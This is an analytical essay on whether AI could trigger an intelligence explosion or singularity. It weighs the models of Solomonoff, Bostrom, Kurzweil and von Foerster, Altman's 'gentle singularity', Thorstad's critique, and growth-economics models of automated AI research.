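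Hanson made the opposite objection, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He thought humanity would eventually reach AI++ anyway, because average IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade and culture also makes people more capable. Chalmers replied that three points per decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would not put them as far beyond people today as people are beyond mice.

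### Faster machines without cleverer ones

Progress could also speed up without any machine becoming more intelligent. In a speed explosion, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Chalmers credits the idea to Solomonoff. Yudkowsky gave a simple version in 1996, in which the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total that approaches four years.

The original model, by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is mainly about having more researchers. It starts when human-level machines are cheap enough to add to the computer science community in large numbers. Let c be the size of that community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

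dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

R is how much the community spends on machines each year, and A is about 0.173. In the first equation, cheaper computing adds researchers faster. In the second, more researchers make the price of computing fall faster. Computing power per dollar would double every four years with a community of constant size 1, and every two years with a community twice as large.

For any positive R, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

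Solomonoff chose the 11-year case, but he expected the equations to fail before growth became infinite and predicted at least a hundredfold increase. He also warned that the fall in computing costs had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Several more seemed to be on the way, but his faith that others would follow rested only on past performance.

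Speed and intelligence can rise separately, but they have a much larger effect together. Suppose each generation takes two years of its designers' thinking time and is 10% more intelligent than the last. If the designers never get faster, a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations, or 98 years. If each generation also thinks twice as fast as the one before, the same 49 generations take less than four years. The total changes little if speed stops rising after ten doublings, at about a thousand times the starting level. All 49 generations would then take about four years and one month.

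Chalmers also argues from speed, in case intelligence itself is close to its limit. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be as far above us as we are above dogs, and perhaps even mice. But to do that much work in a second, it would need the equivalent of hundreds of brilliant minds, each running nearly 160 million times faster than a human one.

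These examples count only thinking time. The writer Kevin Kelly objects that faster thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. *Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group on a book by Bostrom, mentions this among the main criticisms of a fast transition.

### How fast the change might be

Chalmers's argument could succeed even if it took decades to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom tried to work out how long it would take in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, his model is

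rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast, but if both double, it rises at the same rate as before.

Bostrom calls the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, and describes three speeds:

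- **A slow takeoff** lasts decades or centuries, so governments have time to try different responses and to create new institutions.
- **A moderate takeoff** lasts months or years. People can respond, but mostly with the institutions they already have.
- **A fast takeoff** lasts minutes, hours or days. People have almost no time to think, so the outcome depends on preparations they have already made.

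Bostrom considers a moderate or fast takeoff more likely than a slow one, partly because machines near human level may be easy to improve. A project could buy much more hardware, or its AI could read the whole internet. Finding a single missing insight might also suddenly make everything else work. He expects little gain in human intelligence from better diet and education, which already have diminishing returns, and genetic enhancement is slow because children take years to grow up.

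His other reason is that optimisation power should rise. Machines that showed promise would attract money and researchers. Later the project might reach what he calls the crossover, where the system does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, gains in the system's intelligence would also add optimisation power.

The effect depends on how recalcitrance changes. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear when recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth is hyperbolic only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Even then, estimating whether a takeoff would last days or decades requires putting numbers into the model, as economists have since tried to do.

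*Superintelligence 6* finds the case for a fast takeoff unconvincing. One comment in the discussion points out that a project would probably use cheap hardware and the text of the internet on its way to human-level AI, so neither would be left to provide a sudden boost at the end. Language models support this, because developers trained them on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could do most skilled work.

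The notes also use renewable energy to test the idea that extra money speeds up progress. Government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but several measures of the technology's performance kept improving along surprisingly straight lines. This is only one example, and effort may matter more in AI, but it is a reason not to assume a rush of investment would bring a takeoff.

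The crossover may also be a long way off. *Superintelligence 6* gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save only 0.05% of it, which barely speeds up the next improvement. The feedback would become strong only if Google's products did a large share of its employees' work. An AI project could likewise attract enormous investment and still depend on the rest of the world for most of what it needs.

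## The view that change speeds up gradually

Kurzweil thinks the feedback has operated in technology as a whole since people first made tools, whereas Bostrom's crossover lies in the future and belongs to one AI project. In Kurzweil's view, the singularity is the steep part of a curve that everyone is already on, so people would live through it step by step.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

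Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that most forecasters wrongly assume the current rate of progress will continue. He says they make this mistake because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

Kurzweil's law depends on two feedback loops. First, people use the best methods of one period to create those of the next, which therefore arrive sooner. For example, engineers design new computer chips on computers that contain the previous chips. Second, as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it attracts more money and researchers, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil regards biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process, in which DNA and then brains sped up later steps.

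Ray Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, so the first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and so on, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000. Either figure is far above the 100 years that a linear forecast would give, but nobody can check them properly because "progress" has no agreed unit.

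The law is easier to test on a single measurable task. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, recalls that biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could read the whole human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. If the amount they read had doubled every year, they would have finished in the fourteenth year. The project announced its completion in 2003, so the sceptics would have made a better forecast by assuming exponential growth, as Kurzweil does.

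The neuroscientist David Linden objects that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding biology. Sequencing a genome has become exponentially faster and cheaper, but understanding of genetics has grown much more slowly. Since the singularity is supposed to transform human life, rapid growth in one input, such as data or computing power, is not enough to show that it will happen.

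### The price of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966. By 2001, he wrote, it was doubling every year.

These figures suggest growth faster than an exponential, which has a constant doubling time. Kurzweil calls it double-exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His numbers fit that description quite well. From 1930 to 1958, the midpoints of his first two periods, the number of doublings per year rose by half, or about 1.5% a year. From 1958 to 2001 it doubled, or rose about 1.6% a year. If the same trend continued, computing per dollar would double every six months or so by 2045, which is fast but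 still finite. Three doubling times are limited evidence, though, and other accelerating curves would also fit them closely.

Ord notes that Kurzweil, who did not think growth would literally become infinite, believed this kind of growth was already visible in the long-run data. When Kurzweil calls the singularity a rupture in human history, he means it would look like one to people who had not enhanced their minds.

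One objection is that exponential curves flatten. Kurzweil agrees that each technology's curve does, but expects another technology to replace it. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and the overall curve kept rising. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that a sixth technology would take over. He later suggested three-dimensional molecular circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, but today's AI systems still run on integrated circuits.

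The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the whole series will flatten too. He argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that an S-curve describes real growth better. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee" of its curve, after which growth would become explosive. If Modis is right, a quantity at its knee can grow only about another hundredfold.

The knee is a weak point in Kurzweil's argument even if the growth never stops. An exponential curve appears to bend sharply at some point on a graph, but the bend moves to a later date if the graph extends further into the future, so the curve itself has no knee.

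### The spacing of milestones

Kurzweil's other main evidence is a chart of important events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line. About two billion years passed between the first life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

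Critics suspect that hindsight produces much of this pattern. People know more about recent events and can't yet tell which will seem important in a thousand years, so they tend to list more of them. Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. Modis also grouped the events into 28 milestones and got a similar result.

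This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory. But the people who made the lists all looked back from roughly the same time, so they could share a bias.

The spacing of the milestones is another reason to be suspicious of the chart. Two billion years is about half the time since life began, and fourteen years is about half the time from the first personal computers to Kurzweil's 2005 book. If each milestone comes halfway between the previous one and the present, infinitely many milestones fit before the present. Taken literally, the line therefore reaches its singularity at whatever date someone draws the chart, and a historian who chose events the same way in 1905 would have found a singularity in that year.

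Technology certainly changed faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, but the chart is much weaker evidence of how fast that change is speeding up now.

### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the two dates he had given before, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

In 2005 he based the earlier date on forecasts for both hardware and software. He estimated that imitating a brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He predicted that brain scans would give engineers working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and that by the end of that decade computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

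Developers built today's language models by training them on text, without first working out how the brain works. Kurzweil's date may still prove about right, but his account of how brain research would lead there has not held up so far.

The date 2045 is more arbitrary, because a curve that never reaches infinity has no point at which a singularity must happen. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Someone who thought a factor of a million was enough would put the singularity earlier on the same curve. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines, so he thinks some people will keep up.

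### Von Foerster's population formula

Von Foerster's population formula is a useful test case for Kurzweil's kind of reasoning, because it too extends a long acceleration into the future. He and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot began with a claim about cooperation. Animals in a crowded place compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they multiply. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural dangers and grow faster. If N is the number of people, this gives

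dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where a and k are constants that the researchers estimated from their 24 population figures. Solving the equation gives

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until the critical date. Their estimate of that date had a margin of about five and a half years either way. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, which is also roughly how Kurzweil's milestones are spaced.

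The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict the critical date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula gave absurd results for the distant past, placing the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates, in billions. The figures are for the middle of the year, except in the last row.

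| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. A 1987 follow-up paper, listed on the website of the systems scientist Umpleby, was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the critical date. IBTimes UK dates the break from the formula to about 1993, and the table also shows the population falling behind in the 1990s.

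The population fell behind the formula because its growth rate had stopped rising decades earlier. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s. The formula needed the rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1993 and 10% in 2017, but the actual rate peaked at just over 2% and then fell. The total population still stayed close to the forecast for about thirty years after the peak, so the total alone would not have revealed the change. Similarly, a high level of AI capability does not by itself show that progress in AI is still speeding up.

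The growth rate fell because of the same kind of progress that had raised it. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine, hygiene and food production had kept more children alive. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, especially as contraception spread and more people moved to cities. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

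Von Foerster and his colleagues had considered whether new conditions might break the trend. Because it had continued through several technological revolutions over a hundred generations, they concluded that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. Kurzweil reasons similarly when he says that computing has survived four changes of technology and will survive the next. Population growth slowed because people chose to have smaller families. That cause does not apply to computing, so the population case does not prove Kurzweil wrong. But it shows that a trend that has lasted through many changes can still be broken by a different kind of change.

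In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. Slower population growth broke the loop, and Alexander says this cancelled the singularity that the failed formula had predicted. AI might restart the loop by letting people use money to create more researchers, without waiting for anyone to be born and grow up.

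### Altman's gentle singularity

The best-known recent version of the gradual view is Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had already started and was so far much less weird than people might have expected. He expected AI systems capable of new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots doing practical tasks in 2027. He thought intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant in the 2030s, and that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall close to that of the electricity it uses.

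He expects several feedback loops to drive this. AI tools already help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Profits from AI pay for more data centres. If people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots might then run the mines and factories that make more robots.

He expects much of ordinary life to stay the same. People in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks society will grow rich quickly enough to consider policies it could not afford before.

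Altman gives a few reasons for expecting people to adapt. People soon take new abilities for granted, so once AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they start asking when it will write a novel. They also find new things to want and do. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago might think many modern jobs were games, but the people who do them take them seriously. And because people care much more about other people than about machines, he expects them to keep finding ways to be useful to each other.

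Altman compares the singularity to a curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind from every point on it. This is correct for exponential growth. At any point, the quantity will be about a thousand times as large after ten more doublings and was about a thousandth as large ten doublings earlier. Altman therefore avoids Kurzweil's mistake of placing a knee at a particular point on the curve.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Altman's essay but accused him of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman does attach conditions. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term. After that, he wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, within broad limits that society sets. But he gives little reason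 to expect either, and gradual progress would not be a reason, since AI could also become dangerous gradually.

His argument about adaptation also depends on how much time people have. The farmer's descendants had a thousand years to get used to modern jobs. Altman suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a month. At that rate, a government that took two years to pass a law would see 240 years' worth of research in the meantime.

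## The case that runaway growth is unsupported

Good's intelligence explosion and Altman's decade of research in a month both require progress to keep accelerating. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading defenders of the idea have given no good reason to expect this. Unlike many other sceptics, he accepts that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

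He considers a strong form of the hypothesis, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. A thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, or 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. In Bostrom's model, it takes less than 18 months.

In a comment on Nicholas Kruus's earlier *Summary* of the paper, a reader asked why the growth has to last. Thorstad answered that a short burst would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not an event horizon. The reader replied that people would cross the horizon as soon as they stopped being the most intelligent beings. Vinge would probably have agreed with the reader, and Thorstad's arguments against runaway growth do much less to rule out machines somewhat more intelligent than us.

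### An improbable claim

Thorstad thinks a claim this large starts out very improbable and so needs very strong evidence. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion one chance in a thousand, then finds evidence that is a hundred times more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. The probability rises only to about 9%. On this view, showing that runaway growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it, is not enough.

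The starting figure matters a great deal here, and Thorstad doesn't derive one. Fast growth can last for decades. By his own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, or about 33-million-fold. But that growth was roughly exponential, and Bostrom's model requires faster growth than that.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but those left are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one, though stricter testing rules probably explain some of that fall. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on farm research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

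Computer chips are the most relevant case. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), the working paper estimated that research productivity in the industry falls by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. For the economy as a whole, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that it halves every 13 years, as *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports.

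Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that firms now get more patents from each unit of research, and that patenting is still associated with rising productivity. After accounting for patents, however, firms' growth has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers another explanation, that ideas may have become harder to sell. This dispute matters for the economy-wide figure but has little bearing on the figure for chips, which is based on researchers per doubling rather than patents or sales.

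Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would have one advantage. People need longer and longer to learn what their predecessors discovered, while machines handle large stores of knowledge easily. But he thinks the main difficulty is that the easy discoveries have already been made, and AI researchers would face it too.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, Thorstad points out that an algorithm can't run faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose engineers can speed up the parts that take nine-tenths of the running time, but not the rest. If they make those parts s times faster, the whole algorithm speeds up by

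1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

With s = 10 it runs 5.3 times faster, and with s = 1,000, 9.9 times faster. It can never run more than ten times faster, however large s is. Thorstad expects similar trouble with hardware, because somebody has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power.

He concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion. His example supports a weaker claim, because it still allows a tenfold speed-up in research, which would fit a decade's work into a year. If just 1% of the work could not be sped up, the limit would be a hundredfold.

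Whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is below 1, even an unlimited number of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of computers can do only a limited amount of effective research. Better software could then cause an explosion only if each advance made the next one easier to find, in which case a human team of constant size could cause one too. An explosion is much more plausible if the elasticity is above 1, because AI researchers can then substitute for computers.

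In the comments on *Summary*, Harris's 2024 account of the paper, RobertM replied that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks. He asked why bottlenecks hadn't stopped machines from surpassing people at games such as chess and Go. Another commenter noted that developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less. These are good answers for software, but they don't address physical delays, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

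Thorstad's examples of physical limits also come from the chip industry. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them into the same space produces more heat than engineers can safely remove, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits mean growth must end at some point, but chips improved millions of times over before reaching this stage.

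### More computing for small gains

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to the resources behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only roughly linearly. Vinge's half-serious Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law describes the same pattern.

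If intelligence had risen in step with transistor counts, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. Thorstad challenges anyone who believes this to say what "intelligent" means here, and why that kind of intelligence would bring a matching ability to design machines. This may be his best point, because transistor counts have grown very quickly but aren't intelligence, and the measures that look more like intelligence have grown much more slowly.

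The result for chess and Go depends on the scale, however. In the standard rating formula, every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither scale is clearly the right one for judging whether intelligence is exploding.

### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, each gain in intelligence brings at least an equal percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad expects the gains in design ability to shrink instead, for the reasons above, and thinks the example of Turing can't show otherwise. The example covers only one moment near the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, but the thesis has to hold over many generations. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent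 than he was and much worse at designing computers.

Bostrom's model is more specific. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1 when the system first contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. The total effort is then 1 + I. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, is 1/I, so the system gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives

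dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

where k is set so that people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. With the system's help, it doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom based the idea of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant but rose eighteen-fold, and that doubling a computer's hardware doesn't double its intelligence.

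Correcting only the figure for effort changes the result little. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they improved about three-million-fold. If effort rose eighteen-fold over that time, each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Recalcitrance then falls as 1/I^0.81 instead of 1/I, and intelligence in the model reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18. So Thorstad's case against the model depends mostly on his claim that intelligence improves far more slowly than hardware.

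His objections to Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are stronger. For example, he notes that Bostrom offers no evidence that a single missing insight would be enough.

### Multiplying the researchers

Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, replied to Thorstad in the discussion under Harris's summary. He argued that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even if ideas keep getting harder to find. This prediction requires AI that can do most economically useful tasks and an economy that can turn its output into more AI workers. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow.

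An equation from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how this works. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = δR^λ / A^β

where δ is a constant, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R stays fixed, the growth rate falls as technology advances, which is what Thorstad predicts. But if better technology brings a proportionate increase in R, the growth rate changes in line with A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β.

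The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort, and it has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. For chips, an eighteen-fold rise in effort and a three-million-fold improvement imply a ratio of about 5. Chip research did not lead to runaway growth, because better chips did not produce a matching number of researchers. AI could change that, since twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of a system. The copies would not need to be more intelligent than the original, which also weakens Thorstad's argument that intelligence rises slowly. His point about bottlenecks still applies, because a million copies might all have to wait for the same experiment.

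Ord gives an extreme example in which capability grows to infinity in a finite time, even though each gain is smaller than the last. Suppose the nth generation of a system adds 1/n to its capability and takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first generation did. The gains add up to infinity, while the total time is about a hundred times the length of the first generation.

Thorstad replied to Sevilla that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them in theory by assuming stronger growth. He had listed them as one reason for doubt and asked for an argument strong enough to outweigh it. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, which he would leave to economists. Matthew Barnett, another participant, saw no distinction between the two, because economists think new technology is the main source of long-run growth. Harris thought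 they differed, since an AI that could do most jobs might still be unable to overpower humanity.

The burden of proof remains with anyone who predicts an explosion, because a model's assumptions can't be proved from the model itself. But RobertM asked what evidence, short of an explosion, would convince Thorstad, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives no clear answer. The working-paper version (Thorstad 2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits the arguments better, because the idea could be true even if Chalmers and Bostrom defended it badly. Measurements of the returns to AI research can test it more directly.

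### Whether intelligence is one thing

Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could explode. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general intelligence they call g. The same abilities need not go together in machines. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* what an intelligence explosion could mean. Chalmers agreed with Hutter that it isn't easy to distinguish an increase in intelligence from an increase in speed.

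Chalmers avoids this problem in the version of his argument based on self-improving abilities, such as programming. Other abilities need not rise in step with programming, as long as a large enough gain in programming eventually raises them. Suppose scientific reasoning becomes superhuman only after programming ability rises a thousandfold. If programming ability grows by 10% in each generation, that takes 73 generations. Happiness might not rise with programming ability, though Chalmers thinks better programmers might be better at designing happy systems.

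Thorstad accepts this reply. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview with Haimes, he said that critics had been wrong to think they could defeat the hypothesis just by asking what intelligence is. He said a combined score on a hundred different tests would suffice, and if machines far outscored everyone on all of them, it would not be very reassuring to hear that this wasn't really intelligence.

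The new version still depends on proportionality, because it requires a capacity in which each improvement leads to another at least as large. Programming is an obvious candidate, since AI systems are software. But making a better AI system also takes data, experiments and computers, so a programmer who is 10% better may not produce a successor that is 10% better.

### What has changed since 2025

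The December 2025 paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that no evidence for Good's hypothesis had emerged in sixty years. According to the paper, no system had kept improving itself on its own, and people controlled the important choices at every stage of training. It also argues that performance had risen smoothly as developers added computing power and data, with no sudden take-off.

Some of this is now out of date. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research that leads to their successors, so the claim that AI can help improve AI is no longer extraordinary. People still set the aims and decide what to train, so nobody has yet shown open-ended self-improvement without human help. Recent systems have also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Some sceptics, though not Thorstad, argued that machines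 would never match people at difficult intellectual work, and these results make that much harder to defend.

The smooth curves were never strong evidence against an explosion, since hyperbolic growth is also smooth. They show how performance depends on computing power and data, whereas an explosion is about how quickly technology improves over time.

Recent progress is weaker evidence against Thorstad's doubts about whether growth can last. A few years of fast improvement can't show that gains will stay proportionate over dozens of generations. Developers also achieved much of that improvement by using far more computing power, so it doesn't show that machines can keep up the pace once extra computers are hard to get. New chip factories and power stations still take years to build, and much of the economy adopts new technology slowly.

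## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

A chip factory takes years to build, but developers can improve an AI system's software in weeks and run the new version on computers they already have. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the system's design, training methods, training data and surrounding code. Recent arguments for an intelligence explosion are therefore mostly about software. The question is whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down if AI systems did all AI research while the stock of computers stayed the same.

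### From more researchers to faster growth

The usual model is the equation that supports Sevilla's reply to Thorstad, which Ord traces to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. With A as the quality of AI software and R as research effort, it becomes

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Economists call the duplication of work behind λ "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only 1.4 times. They call the growing difficulty behind β "fishing out". If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, A rises by the same amount every year.

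Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that A measures how efficiently the software uses computers. Then R = CA, where C is the amount of computing power, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the general growth equation dA/dt = kAʳ, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore exponential if λ equals β, hyperbolic if λ is larger, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. For example, if r = ½, A eventually grows in proportion to the square of the time elapsed.

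Most published estimates are of the returns to research effort, λ/β, not this exponent. Returns of 2 mean that doubling research effort eventually quadruples the quality of the software. Economists often call these returns r as well, which is confusing because they equal the exponent only in special cases. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 but the returns are 2. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, so either shows whether progress would accelerate.

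*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes faster depends on how many papers it takes.

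| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If the number of papers needed triples, returns are about 0.6 and progress slows. If it rises by only half, returns are about 1.7 and the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

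Progress can slow down and still be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which returns are 0.7 and the software's first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet the software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

In this version of the model, the AI researchers increase in number but not in intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. It is unclear how much that would add, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one much more intelligent researcher.

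### Improvement in rounds

In these equations, improvement is continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A new model must be trained before it can help design its successor. Ord argues that the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it equals 12/(12 − t) after t months and reaches infinity at 12 months. If the improvements instead arrive once a month, each round adds A²/12.

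| Month | Continuous | Monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 12 | 4.9 |
| 12 | infinite | 6.9 |
| 15 | no value | 55 |
| 18 | no value | 5.9 million |

The monthly version never reaches infinity, because by any date it has gone through a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. It still passes five million within a year and a half, so the difference might not reassure people living through it much.

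Ord proves that growth of this kind reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if its infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. Solomonoff's rounds, each taking half as long as the last, meet the first condition. Rounds that take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on do not, because their total time grows without limit.

Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If A starts at 1 and each of those slowly shrinking rounds multiplies it by 2 to the power A, the first three rounds bring it to 2, 8 and 2,048. The fourth, which ends after about two years and one month, brings it to a number with 620 digits. Even so, A does not become infinite at any date.

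Growth that is faster than exponential but always finite is a narrow special case in the continuous equations, but it is what normally happens when improvement comes in rounds. In Ord's example, a capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the capability would be finite at every date, though an economist using the standard equation would conclude that growth was hyperbolic.

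Doubling times can mislead in the same way. If a system's capability doubles in one year, quadruples in the next and grows sixteenfold in the third, its doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three. But the time between generations has not changed, so this growth could continue forever without capability becoming infinite.

### How an explosion would end

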